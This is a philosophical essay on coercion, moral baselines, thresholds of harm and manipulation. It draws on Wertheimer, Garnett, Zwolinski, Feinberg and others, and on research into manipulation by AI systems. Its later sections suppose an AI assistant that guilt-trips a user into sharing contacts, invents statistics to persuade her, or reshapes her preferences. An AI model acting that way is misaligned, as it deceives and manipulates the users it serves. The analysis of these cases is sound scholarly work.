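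He tried to prevent this by restricting which preferences count. For example, they must concern what the other party might do, not what he might fail to do, so a shopkeeper doesn't threaten his customers by failing to give his goods away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* suggest that some ordinary dealings will still count as coercive despite these restrictions, and cite a result that Gorr accepted: if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee, Smith's proposal is coercive.

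### The argument for a moral baseline

What a person ought to have seems a firmer standard than what she is used to or what she would like. In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Wertheimer made it the first part of a two-part test. A proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be:

$$V(r) < V(b_m).$$

Wertheimer thought that one part of the test for coercion usually depends on whether the proposer says he will violate the recipient's rights. The other part is whether the recipient has any reasonable choice but to give in.

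Much of the support for this view comes from pairs of similar cases. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems to coerce his employee, while one who says "Do your job or I will fire you" does not. In both cases she loses her job if she refuses. But she has a right not to be fired for refusing sex, and no right to keep the job while neglecting her work.

Michael Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, discusses two cases from Wertheimer. In the first, a private pharmacist asks a patient for \$50, a fair price, for medicine the patient urgently needs. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands \$50 for himself before handing it over. Both patients must pay \$50 or go without, but only the second seems to have grounds to demand his money back. The obvious explanation is that he already had a right to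 the medicine.

These pairs don't prove that the baseline must be moral, because the predicted baseline gives the same verdicts. Public pharmacies normally give patients their medicine free, and employees who do their jobs normally keep them. The pairs become more convincing if we change what is normal. Suppose every public pharmacist in the country has taken bribes for decades, and managers throughout an industry demand sex from their staff. On the predicted baseline, the corrupt pharmacist and the lecherous employer are now making offers, yet their victims have just as much to complain about as before.

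Someone who wants to avoid moral premises could look for a different fact, such as what the pharmacist's contract requires of him. Garnett accepts that we should always be able to find such a non-moral difference, because moral differences depend on non-moral ones. The argument for moralised accounts is that the contract matters here only because it gives the patient a right to free medicine.

The other main argument concerns consent and blame. We often call something coercion to say that an agreement doesn't bind, or that someone deserves less blame for what she did. According to Kiener, defenders of moralised accounts hold that in many cases pressure has these effects only if it was wrongful. A patient who pays the private pharmacist because he fears for his health is under heavy pressure, but his payment is valid.

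### Which rights set the baseline

A moral baseline is unclear wherever the moral theory behind it is unclear. Suppose a passer-by says he will rescue a drowning man for \$10,000. This is an offer on the predicted baseline if the man would otherwise drown, but a threat on the moral baseline if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether refusing an easy rescue violates anyone's rights. If it doesn't, the proposal is not a threat on Wertheimer's test, whatever price the passer-by asks.

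Wertheimer did not think one baseline was right for every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout from an ethics course, sets out three that he considered: the predicted baseline, the moral baseline and a "phenomenological" one, which concerns how the recipient sees the proposal. The drowning man is likely to compare the proposal with his situation in the water and feel that he has received an offer, whatever the price. Even so, on Wertheimer's analysis, deciding whether coercion is wrongful or reduces someone's responsibility seems to require the moral baseline.

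Blackmail raises a different problem. Suppose a man threatens to report a woman's crimes to the police unless she enrols in a clinical trial. She has no right to his silence, so refusing leaves her no worse off than she ought to be, and his proposal is not a threat under Wertheimer's first test. Yet this looks like a clear case of coercion. Kiener reports that some defenders of moralised accounts therefore also count it as illegitimate to tie an act one is free to perform to a demand that has no proper connection with it. That seems right about blackmail, but it means that comparison with a moral baseline is not enough, even for someone who accepts moral premises.

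### Objections to moralised accounts

If someone asks why it was wrong for the employer to say "Sleep with me or I will fire you", a natural answer is that he coerced his employee. On a moralised account, his threat counts as coercion only because what he threatened was wrong. Critics say this makes the answer circular, or at least redundant, because we must identify the wrong before we can identify the coercion.

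A defender of the moralised baseline can reply that the explanation isn't circular, because it involves two separate wrongs. Firing someone for refusing sex is wrong whatever she decides. That makes the employer's proposal coercive, and the coercion would make her consent invalid. This reply works when people agree about whether the threatened act is wrong, but it is less useful when they don't. Suppose a country threatens to stop selling grain to its neighbour unless the neighbour changes a law. Observers may all call this coercion while disagreeing about whether the country has a right to stop selling. On a moralised account, they should have to settle whether it has that right before they can say whether the threat is coercive.

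Police and courts present a harder problem. A robber who says "Give me the money or I will shoot" and a police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" both seem to be coercing someone, although the officer may be fully justified. A gang that threatens to destroy a shop unless its owner pays protection money uses much the same technique as a state that threatens to seize property from people who don't pay their taxes. But if the taxes are just, the state doesn't propose to leave anyone worse off than she ought to be. William Edmundson accepts the consequence that enforcing just laws isn't coercive, and so needs no special justification as coercion.

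Many philosophers would rather say that the police coerce people justifiably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wertheimer himself among those who see no problem with this. One defense of this view is that a threat need only infringe a right that people *ordinarily* have. Locking someone up ordinarily violates her rights, so threatening to do it is coercive even when a good reason outweighs those rights.

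In an example from Garnett, the owner of a walled garden says he will keep a visitor out unless she signs a contract. Restricting where people can go ordinarily needs a justification too, but the visitor can't escape the contract by claiming coercion. If going against an outweighed right is enough for coercion, the owner coerces his visitor, and if it is not enough, the just police officer doesn't coerce the gunman. One can call both of them coercive only to a first approximation, as Garnett does with the garden, but then calling the owner coercive no longer shows that anything is wrong with the contract.

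### Hale, Zwolinski and the market

The dispute matters for economics. Many defenders of free markets say that voluntary exchange is never coercive, because coercion requires violating someone's rights. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026), who is sympathetic to markets, argues that this definition makes the claim empty. Whether an employer acts within his rights depends on whether he is entitled to his factory. If someone doubts that the existing distribution of property is just, pointing out that exchanges within it violate no property rights does not address the doubt.

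The best-known alternative comes from Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, who argued in 1923 that markets are full of coercion.

1. Owning a factory gives the owner a right to exclude other people from it.
2. The state enforces that right, if necessary by sending the police.
3. The owner's power to exclude people narrows what they can do.
4. So private property is coercive.

Hale meant this as a description, not a criticism. He thought workers also coerce owners when they withhold their labour. He wrote that if the law transferred a factory from its owner to public officials, the officials would have as much power to constrain people as the owner had.

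Zwolinski replies that the same argument applies to people's bodies. People have a right to exclude others from using their bodies, the state enforces that right, and their refusals narrow what others can do. Someone who declines to donate a kidney would therefore be coercing the patient who needs it. A defender of Hale might exempt bodies because people control them without the law's help. Zwolinski answers that the law protects bodies at least as forcefully as property, and that exempting "natural" powers brings back a moral judgement about which exclusions are legitimate.

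Hale could accept the verdict on the kidney, since he never claimed that coercion was bad. The objection is a bigger problem for people who now use his argument to condemn capitalism, including progressive legal scholars in the Law and Political Economy movement and conservatives such as the writer Sohrab Ahmari. If the amount of coercion is the same under every system, as Hale's argument implies, it can't be a reason to prefer one system to another.

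Zwolinski proposes to identify coercion without moral premises and then grade its seriousness. On this view, people coerce someone when they use power backed by institutions to restrict her options. How serious the coercion is depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. A worker in a town with a single employer, who must take a dangerous job or go hungry, suffers serious coercion. A worker who can choose among many decent employers and fall back on unemployment insurance suffers much less, and a homeowner who keeps strangers off her lawn coerces them only trivially.

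A reader of Zwolinski's blog pointed out that a lone bandit coerces his victims with no institution behind him. Dropping the reference to institutions fixes this, but it is harder to say what counts as restricting options. Almost any rule leaves someone with fewer options than she would have under some other rule, so the first step identifies coercion nearly everywhere, as Hale did. The grading then has to distinguish the company town from the lawn by judging which options are important, and that again requires value judgments.

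Zwolinski himself describes the second step as evaluative, but the order of the steps still makes a practical difference. The worker in the company town can complain of coercion without first proving that she has a right to a better job, and both sides can then argue about how serious the coercion is.

### Coercion as a wrong and coercion as a bad

Garnett thinks the two camps have been analysing different concepts. Sometimes we ask whether someone was coerced because we want to know whether another person wronged her, whether she deserves blame or whether her promise binds her. At other times we want to know whether her life is going badly because she is under someone else's control. Garnett accepts a moralised account of the first concept and offers a non-moralised account of the second.

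Three of his cases illustrate the difference. A man tells his partner, who can't imagine life without him, that he will leave her unless she breaks with her religious community. A buyer offers a destitute man \$1,000 for a kidney, far less than the market price. A government threatens drunk drivers with a fair penalty. None of these proposals would violate anyone's rights, since the woman has no right to the relationship, the destitute man has no right to the buyer's money, and the driver has no right to drive drunk unpunished. Still, many people feel that at least one of them is coercive.

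On Garnett's non-moralised account, what these people suffer is subjection to another person's will. It has three conditions:

- She acts because she believes it is her only way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
- The other person has brought this about in order to get her to act, either by making the belief true or by making her hold it.
- He is not moved only by the considerations that move her.

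The last condition exempts ordinary kindness. A man who gives a painkiller to a woman in agony may leave her no acceptable choice but to take it, yet both want only to relieve her pain. If he also wants to test a new drug on her, and she doesn't share that aim, she is subject to his will in that respect.

The kidney seller meets all three conditions, even though selling may be the best thing he can do. He would meet them just as fully if the buyer offered a million dollars, but it would then be much harder to say that the buyer exploited him. In a contrasting case, a customs official threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless he pays a \$100 bribe. Replacing the tie would cost \$110. The traveller pays, and has a right to his money back, but he could easily have refused. The official has coerced him in the sense that concerns wrongs, but has not subjected him to anyone's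 will.

This explains much of the disagreement about wages. If a worker must take a dangerous job or starve, and the employer is within his rights to offer it, Garnett can say that the contract is valid and that being at the employer's command makes the worker's life worse. Oddly, a similar offer from a second employer would free the worker from both employers, provided the worker found each job acceptable. Garnett accepts this and replies that critics of capitalism can grant that competition helps. The important question is then how often workers have such a choice.

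His account avoids moral premises, but it isn't structural, because it depends on the buyer's purpose and the seller's beliefs. In another of his examples, a robber would have collapsed from a heart attack if his victim had refused to pay. The victim could have kept both his money and his life, but he didn't know that, and the robber still coerced him.

### The saved files in numbers

One test is the case of the woman whose AI assistant service told her to share her contacts by Friday or lose her files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the possible outcomes have these values for her.

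| Outcome | Value to her |
|---|---|
| She keeps her files on the service and her contacts private | 100 |
| She keeps her contacts private and has an exported copy of the files | 80 |
| She keeps her files but gives up the contacts | 70 |
| She keeps her contacts private but loses the files | 20 |

If she accepts, she ends up at 70. If she refuses, the company deletes everything and gives her no copy, so she ends up at 20. Accepting therefore leaves her 50 better off than refusing, whatever the company owes her. The threat test compares the 20 she would get by refusing with a baseline.

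| Baseline | Value | Refusing, compared with the baseline | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company was going to delete the files anyway | 20 | 0 | An offer |
| She is entitled to a copy | 80 | −60 | A threat |
| The company promised to keep the files | 100 | −80 | A threat |

More than one row can apply at once. If the company was going to delete the files without giving her the copy it owes her, the predicted baseline is 20 and the moral baseline is 80, as in the slave case. Under Nozick's rule, the moral baseline then applies, because she would rather have the copy. If only the predicted baseline counted, the company could make its threats count as offers by planning the deletion first. That would be a serious loophole if the company owed her a copy, though harmless if it owed her nothing.

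Garnett's non-moralised account gives the same answer in every row. The user shares her contacts to avoid losing her files, and the company has made sharing the only way to keep them because it wants the contacts. Whether she is subject to the company's will depends on how bad the loss would be for her, not on who was entitled to what. But the account doesn't settle whether she can demand that the company delete the contacts afterwards.

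The law can safely stand in for morality as a baseline only if the law is just, and judging that takes a moral premise. A defender of structural definitions might try to get the moral rows without such premises, by reading the contract and the relevant law. This works well for the files, because an observer can check whether the company promised storage or whether a statute gives customers a copy without having an opinion about what companies ought to do. The method fails in the slave case. Where the law allowed owners to beat their slaves, a legal baseline gives the same answer as the predicted one, and the owner's proposal counts as an offer.

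So a purely structural definition can supply the values, the subtraction and a verdict for each row, but it can't determine which row applies. It can still narrow a dispute considerably. The company and its customer might agree that refusing leaves her 60 worse off than a copy would have, and that the company never meant to provide one. If the law doesn't mention copies, they could still disagree about whether the company owes her one, and no further fact about her options would settle that.

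## How large a difference is enough

Suppose the storage company and its customer agree on the baseline, which is that the company owes her a copy of her files. If she refuses to share her contacts, she will be worse off than she is entitled to be, so the company's message is a threat. The company still may not have coerced her, because the threatened loss might be too small. Philosophers have measured how serious a threat is in at least four ways, and these measures can give different results.

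### Four thresholds for coercion

The simplest test is whether the loss, compared with the baseline, exceeds some amount $t$. For some purposes $t$ could be zero. The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that consent is invalid if someone gives it because she believes, or suspects, that refusing would bring an illegitimate penalty. His condition sets no minimum size for the penalty. The case of the customs official and the necktie supports him, since the traveller has a right to his money back even though he could easily have refused. For defining coercion, though, zero seems too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we would probably resist saying that a trivial threat coerced someone, even if she acted to avoid it.

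Raising $t$ creates another difficulty, because a billionaire can lose a great deal and still have everything she needs, while a much smaller loss can leave a poor tenant hungry. An absolute floor $f$ avoids this by ignoring how far the person falls and considering only $r$, the situation in which refusing leaves her:

$$V(r)<f.$$

Allen Wood's account of coercion is of this kind, since it depends on whether a person has any acceptable alternative to what she does. Serena Olsaretti holds, in Kiener's summary, that a threat coerces people when it would make them "unacceptably" worse off, and she uses an objective list of needs to decide what is unacceptable.

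Wertheimer's case of a patient with gangrene shows that a floor can't be the whole test for valid consent. Her doctor tells her that she will probably die unless her leg is amputated. She has no acceptable alternative to the operation, but nobody thinks this makes her consent invalid. Wertheimer says the same about the mother who accepts the lecherous millionaire's terms to save her child.

Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, thinks the two cases differ. The patient would most like to keep both her life and her leg, which medicine can't offer her. The mother would most like to get her child the surgery without having to sleep with anyone, and only the way her society pays for health care prevents that. Forbidding doctors to propose amputations would help no patients, but forbidding offers like the millionaire's might help poor women in the long run by preventing a market in which the most desperate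 accept such terms. This is a reason to treat the two proposals differently, but it depends on the effects of a rule and not on any difference in the women's options, because the mother and the patient are equally short of acceptable ones.

For Frankfurt, a threat is bad enough to coerce only if it makes the victim so desperate to escape the penalty that he will comply whether or not he thinks it reasonable. This would explain why the victim isn't responsible for what he does. But most people who hand over a wallet at gunpoint are making a sensible decision, and few other philosophers think the victim's will must break down for a threat to be coercive.

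Feinberg instead measures pressure by degrees. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout from an ethics course, explains that he subtracts the badness of complying from the badness of the threatened harm. Suppose betraying one's comrades has a badness of 10 and pouring someone a cup of coffee a badness of 1. A threatened harm with a badness of 8 exerts a pressure of $8-10=-2$ towards betrayal and $8-1=7$ towards pouring the coffee. According to the handout, coercion proper begins when this difference rises above zero. The calculation is good for predicting whether someone will give in, but less useful for measuring how badly the threat affects her, because for any given threat the pressure is greatest when the demand is smallest.

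How bad a threatened outcome is depends on the victim's own values. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man has a pathological terror of being patted on the back, and someone who knows this threatens to pat him unless he signs away most of his possessions. The threat puts enormous pressure on him, although a pat would deprive him of nothing on any list of needs. The example seems less strange given that the threatener chose a pat because it would work on this man as a beating would on others. Feinberg would use the victim's own values where only the victim's interests are at stake, but he accepts that courts usually need an outside standard because they can't know what each person fears.

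The second part of Wertheimer's test concerns whether the victim is entitled to give in. In Kiener's examples, one person must kill someone or have her flowers trampled, and another must damage a car or have her arm cut off. The first isn't entitled to give in, but the second probably is. This part of the test differs from Feinberg's subtraction because harm to other people counts even if the victim doesn't care about it. A gardener who loved her flowers and cared nothing for human life would feel strong pressure to kill, but she wouldn't be entitled to.

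### The saved files with a backup

In the earlier example, the customer ends up at 70 if she shares her contacts and at 20 if she refuses. She would be at 80 if the company gave her the copy it owes her. Now suppose she has a slightly outdated backup on her laptop, so that refusing leaves her at 75 and the other figures stay the same. The results below apply the thresholds with a floor of 30 and a minimum loss of 10, both invented.

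| Threshold | No backup: refusing leaves her at 20 | Backup: refusing leaves her at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss compared with the copy she is owed | Met, by 60 | Met, by 5 |
| A loss of more than 10 | Met | Not met |
| A result below the floor of 30 | Met | Not met |
| Feinberg's pressure above zero | Met, at 50 | Not met, at −5 |
| Frankfurt's irresistible desire | Depends on her state of mind | Depends on her state of mind |
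| Wertheimer's entitlement to give in | Probably met | Probably not met |

The company's message is a threat in both columns. With the backup, however, she does better by refusing than by sharing, so she has no reason to comply if she knows about the backup. If she has forgotten it, she will choose as if refusing would leave her at 20. The pressure Feinberg describes and the desire Frankfurt describes are then as strong as before, but a floor based on her real options still isn't met.

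Whether the customer is entitled to give in also depends on how it would affect her friends, since the contacts are their phone numbers. If one friend is hiding from a violent ex-husband and the company sells the numbers it collects, the customer should probably refuse even without a backup. The choice of floor also matters, because if 76 were the lowest acceptable level, refusing would put her below it with or without the backup.

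### One threat, several purposes

Kiener imagines someone who threatens to break a woman's window unless she kills somebody. The threat wrongfully interferes with her, but it would not come close to excusing the killing. If the demand were instead to sign a contract, the same threat might not invalidate her signature either, because she may have other ways to escape the threat or could claim compensation for the window.

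Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, argues that claims about coercion serve different moral purposes. The law professor Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2018) explains in *Consent and Coercion* that, on his view, such a claim may be about whether the person who made the threat acted wrongly or whether the person who gave in has an excuse. In Berman's example, Charles threatens to throw eggs at David's house unless David kills Edward. Charles has wronged David merely by making the threat, but David would have no excuse for the killing.

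An excuse doesn't require a wrongful threat either. Suppose a driver can escape death only by running over two people in the road. Many criminal law scholars think her excuse should be the same whether a gunman or a falling rock is about to kill her. So on Berman's view, the amount of pressure on her matters to her excuse, while any threat that puts improper pressure on her can be enough to condemn the gunman.

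Berman uses this distinction to explain an example of Frankfurt's. A court may refuse to hear a prisoner's confession because the police threatened to beat him, while the accomplices he named deny that he was really coerced. In Berman's view, they reach different answers because the court is judging what the police did and the accomplices are judging whether the prisoner should have held out.

Ferzan accepts Berman's two types of coercion and applies them to consent, which Berman did not discuss in detail. Kiener describes her view as one on which the conditions for coercion stay the same but apply more or less strictly in different contexts. Ferzan's article supports this only for the pressure needed to undermine a choice. Someone who commits a crime under threat passes the harm to a third party, while someone who consents under threat bears it herself. Invalidating consent may therefore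 take a smaller threat than excusing a crime. A threat to break someone's finger wouldn't excuse her for killing, but it would surely free her from a contract she signed because of it.

Ferzan also goes beyond Berman by arguing that someone who makes a wrongful threat may not take advantage of the consent it helps produce, even if the threat was too weak to undermine the other person's choice. She compares this to the legal principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong, and considers taking advantage of such consent a less serious wrong than acting without any effective consent. Her subject is sexual offences, but her argument would also apply to the customer with a backup. If the customer shared her contacts partly because of the company's threat, the company couldn't rely on her agreement, even though she could have refused without losing much.

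The same agreement can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. According to *Coercion, compulsion, force*, Feinberg thinks the mother's consent is voluntary enough to give the millionaire a defence against a charge of rape, but not voluntary enough to let him sue her if she breaks the agreement. Slobogin and Weisburd (2024) similarly find that American law often requires a choice to be "voluntary" to be valid, but that the word's meaning varies immensely with context.

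Another reason not to base the threshold on the victim's situation alone is that people who make threats, unlike bad weather, respond to the rules for judging their victims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the law readily excuses people who give in, giving in becomes more reasonable and threats become more useful. A stricter rule may discourage threats, but it does so by blaming some people who faced terrible choices.

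### A decent level as the threshold for harm

Theories of harm can also use a floor. The philosopher Lukas Meyer, who works on what people owe to future generations, has argued that one way to harm a person is to cause her life to fall below a certain level. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default utility in a similar way, but falling below it is only one of several conditions for harm.

A floor is useful when a person would not otherwise have existed. In a kind of case that Derek Parfit made famous, a couple learn that a child they conceive now will have a painful illness. If they wait two months, they will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, who will be healthy. They don't wait, and their daughter has a hard life that she is still glad to have. She isn't worse off than she would have been, because if they had waited, she would never have been born. It is therefore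 hard to explain on the counterfactual comparative account how the decision could have harmed her.

The same problem affects large policies. A policy that uses up a country's resources also changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, the people who live with the results might never have existed without the policy.

If harm means causing someone to live below a decent level, we don't need to compare her life with non-existence. If the decent level is 30 and the daughter's life has a value of 20, her parents have harmed her by creating her. If her life has a value of 40 instead, they haven't harmed her, even if the healthy child would have had a life worth 90. Many people still think the couple should have waited in that case, so the reason must be something other than harm to the daughter.

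A floor also gives odd results for people who already exist. A thief who takes a million dollars from a billionaire leaves her far above any reasonable floor, so if the floor is the only test, he does her no harm. Meyer avoids this by combining the floor with the ordinary comparison, so that an act can harm a person either by making her worse off than she would have been or by causing her to live below the floor.

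This combination must be applied carefully to rescues. If a surgeon saves a dying patient who then lives at 20, the surgeon has in a sense caused her to live below 30. A defender can reply that the surgeon could not bring the patient up to the floor and chose the best available result, whereas the couple could have avoided creating a life below it. It is still hard to say where the floor belongs. If the floor is the standard of living people have a right to, the account needs the same moral premises as a moral baseline for coercion.

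### Small losses to many people

A threshold that ignores trivial losses works well for a dispute between two people, but less well for a company that affects millions. Suppose an AI assistant with 100 million users asks each of them every day to share their contacts, and it takes five seconds to dismiss the request. Together they lose

$$100{,}000{,}000\times 5\ \text{seconds}=500{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

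or about 139,000 hours a day. Over a year each user loses about half an hour, and all of them together lose about 51 million hours. If a working life lasts 80,000 hours, that is roughly 630 working lives.

Suppose a regulator counts lost time as harm only if it exceeds one hour per person per year. The total harm is then zero. If the company changes the screen so that dismissing it takes ten seconds, each user loses about 61 minutes a year, and the total rises to 101 million hours. The period matters as much as the threshold, because a limit of one hour *per day* would never count these losses.

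In a story that Jonathan Glover told in 1975, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred beans. At first each bandit steals one villager's whole lunch. Later the bandits become uneasy, so each takes one bean from every villager instead. The villagers are just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. If a bandit's effect on a single villager had to be noticeable to count as harm, none of the bandits would have harmed anyone. Someone who uses many apps that each waste a few seconds of her day is in a similar position, so it makes sense to add up a person's losses from every source before deciding whether they are trivial.

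Adding up losses across different people is more controversial. Thomas Scanlon imagines a technician who is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers are watching, although enough small disappointments would outweigh his pain if we simply summed the losses.

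Scanlon's case is a good reason not to let 51 million lost hours outweigh a disaster for one user. It is a weaker reason to ignore those hours when the only thing to weigh against them is the company's wish for more phone numbers. Five seconds of annoyance wouldn't invalidate anyone's consent to share her contacts, but a regulator judging the company can still count the total time lost.

Averages can also make large losses look small. Suppose a fault gives each of the 100 million users a one-in-a-million chance of losing all their saved files, a loss of 80 points. The expected loss is only 0.00008 points per user, which is below any sensible threshold, but about a hundred people will lose their files.

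## What a comparison of options leaves out: manipulation, changed preferences and unexercised power

The storage company could also get its customer's contacts without making any of her options worse. Its assistant might mention, during a friendly chat, that her friends will feel shut out if she doesn't share their numbers. She could say no and keep both her files and the contacts. If she says yes, the company has threatened no loss that could be measured against a threshold, but the way it got the contacts still seems wrong.

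### Influence that leaves every option in place

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*). It interferes with the way she chooses among them. Allen Wood's definition of coercion leads to the same contrast. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wood, in a volume edited by Coons and Weber (2014), defines coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. The paper adds that coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact, and that the coercer relies on it. A robber needs his victim to see that her life is worth more than her wallet, while a manipulator usually needs his victim to get something wrong.

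If that is right, a definition based only on options will miss manipulation. A defender can answer that the definition of coercion was never meant to cover manipulation, and that the definition of harm covers it through its results. In the earlier figures, keeping her files and her contacts private is worth 100 to the customer, and keeping the files but giving up the contacts is worth 70. If she would have kept the contacts private without the remark about her friends, the remark harmed her by 30.

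That answer works when manipulation turns out badly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm in the process. Suppose an assistant uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting. She ends up healthier, so on the counterfactual account she has benefited, but the assistant has still bypassed her judgement. Honest argument can also end badly. In the paper's example, good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but she cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

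One could count the smoker's lost autonomy as a harm and subtract it from her gain, but only after establishing that the assistant manipulated her. Comparing her health with and without the conversation doesn't establish that.

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its training reward. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how it is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. For harm, they consider the same counterfactual comparison as Richens and colleagues.

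They don't combine these into a definition, because each one raises problems. An incentive to manipulate isn't enough, since a system may never learn to act on it. Nor does manipulation seem to require one, since a system with random settings could in principle produce a manipulative message by chance. Manipulation may not require harm either. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, mostly because people don't bother to change a default, and many people approve of the result.

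Covertness looks more promising as a mark of manipulation, though it may not be required. Roessler and Susser (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by exploiting her vulnerabilities. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably required. They count an influence the person knows about as persuasion if she agrees to it and as coercion if she doesn't. This division seems to miss cases like nagging. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and his parents don't welcome the nagging, but he hardly coerces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as evidence against defining manipulation as hidden influence.

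Some of these open tactics do change a person's options a little. A man who says he will sulk unless his friend cancels a trip has made going on the trip less attractive. If he wouldn't normally sulk, this is a threat under the threat test, though usually one too small to coerce. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes emotional manipulation by stipulation. The stipulation is unnecessary under a structural definition, which can count a sulk as a very small penalty.

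### Counting options as she sees them

Lies are harder to treat as fines. Suppose the company tells its customer that it will delete her files on Friday unless she shares her contacts, but it does not intend to delete anything. She would keep her files if she refused, so her real options are as good as before, but she gives in because she believes she would lose them.

An obvious repair is to count her options as she perceives them. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, notes that a threat may leave someone's actual options alone and still change her perceived ones. He suggests that anyone who explains the wrong of coercion by lost options should therefore use the perceived ones. Let $\hat V(r)$ be how well the customer *expects* to fare if she refuses. The threat test becomes

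$$\hat V(r)<V(b).$$

She expects 20 and the baseline is 100, so the bluff is as large a threat as a sincere one. The repair also explains how a robber can coerce someone with a fake gun, and why a customer who has forgotten she has a backup feels as much pressure as one who has none.

By itself, though, it treats all bad news alike. If a bank tells a customer that her savings aren't insured, as she thought they were, leaving them there suddenly looks much worse to her. The bank has done her a favour. To separate it from the storage company, we need to compare what she expects from an option $o$ with what would really happen if she took it:

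$$|\hat V(o)-V(o)|.$$

The company's lie creates a gap of $|20-100|=80$, while the bank's warning closes one. The measure also covers misleading someone with true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. You now think flying is more dangerous than it is, so there is a gap even though he said nothing false.

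So the structural approach can deal with much of deception, but it has more difficulty with tactics that leave a person's beliefs accurate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon who mentions survival to get his way has told the patient the truth, and she has an accurate idea of her chance of living. If "perceived options" includes how attractive each option *feels*, his wording does change them. But by that definition, graphic pictures of what smoking does to people also change the viewer's perceived options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such pictures are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new.

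To sort these cases, we need a standard for how attractive an option ought to feel. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation, beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of it. Fear falls short, for example, when it is out of proportion to the danger. By this standard, the remark about the customer's friends is manipulative if they wouldn't care whether she shares their numbers, and may be fair comment if they would. The standard needn't be a moral one, but applying it takes more than a list of her options before and after the remark.

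Even this doesn't cover everything people call manipulation. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against what he describes as the dominant view, that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert their target's rational capacities. In his example, James wants to inherit Jacques's fortune and knows that Jacques would see no reason to go on living if there were no God. James gives Jacques arguments for atheism that James himself considers good. Jacques accepts them and kills himself, as James hoped. James relied on Jacques to reason well, so if this is manipulation, James's aim must be what makes it so.

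One could reply that James did something monstrous through honest argument, and that "manipulation" is the wrong name for it. No agreed theory settles the matter, and Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophy still lacks a wide theory of manipulation.

### When the influence changes what she wants

All of this assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same, so that one function $V$ can measure both situations. If an influence changes what she wants, we have two functions, which may give different results.

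Suppose she spends her evenings writing a novel. The assistant is such good company that, after several months, she would rather chat with it than write. Her preferences before and after look like this, with invented numbers.

| | An evening writing | An evening chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Old preferences, $U_1$ | 10 | 4 |
| New preferences, $U_2$ | 3 | 9 |

Without the assistant's influence she would be writing and would have her old preferences. As things are, she chats and has the new ones. The loss is

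$$U_1(\text{writing})-U_1(\text{chatting})=10-4=6$$

by her old preferences, but

$$U_2(\text{writing})-U_2(\text{chatting})=3-9=-6$$

by her new ones, which means a gain of 6. We could also judge each life by the preferences she has while living it. That gives $10-9=1$, a small loss.

If we judge each life by its own preferences, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the numbers in the bottom row to 6 and 18 leaves the new preferences the same. She is still worse off by her old preferences and better off by her new ones. But the mixed comparison is now $10-18=-8$, a large gain instead of a small loss. That comparison is meaningful only if a point of satisfaction for the novelist is worth the same as a point for the person who likes to chat, and we can't learn that from her choices alone.

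A defender of the counterfactual account can point out that $V$ need not measure how well her preferences are satisfied. The assistant harmed her if writing a novel is better for her whatever she wants, but not if pleasure is all that matters and she enjoys the chats more. This answers the objection to the definition, but it gives little help to people who build assistants to give users what they want, since they would have to decide what is good for users instead.

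If we judged the outcome by her old preferences because the assistant had not yet influenced them, we would have to call a good deal of education harmful. A student who would rather play games than learn algebra may come to love algebra, but judged by her old preferences, she would still have been better off playing games. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it had no effect on what she believes. They also argue that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system (software that chooses which posts or videos to show) to get them to learn more mathematics.

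They suggest asking users what they want to want. Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The customer in the example would say beforehand that she hoped to keep writing and afterwards that she was glad she stopped, so her two answers would disagree, just as the two utility functions did. The case for relying on her first answer is stronger here than in the algebra example, because the question is about how she wants her preferences to develop. But a company that profits from the chatting may not like that answer.

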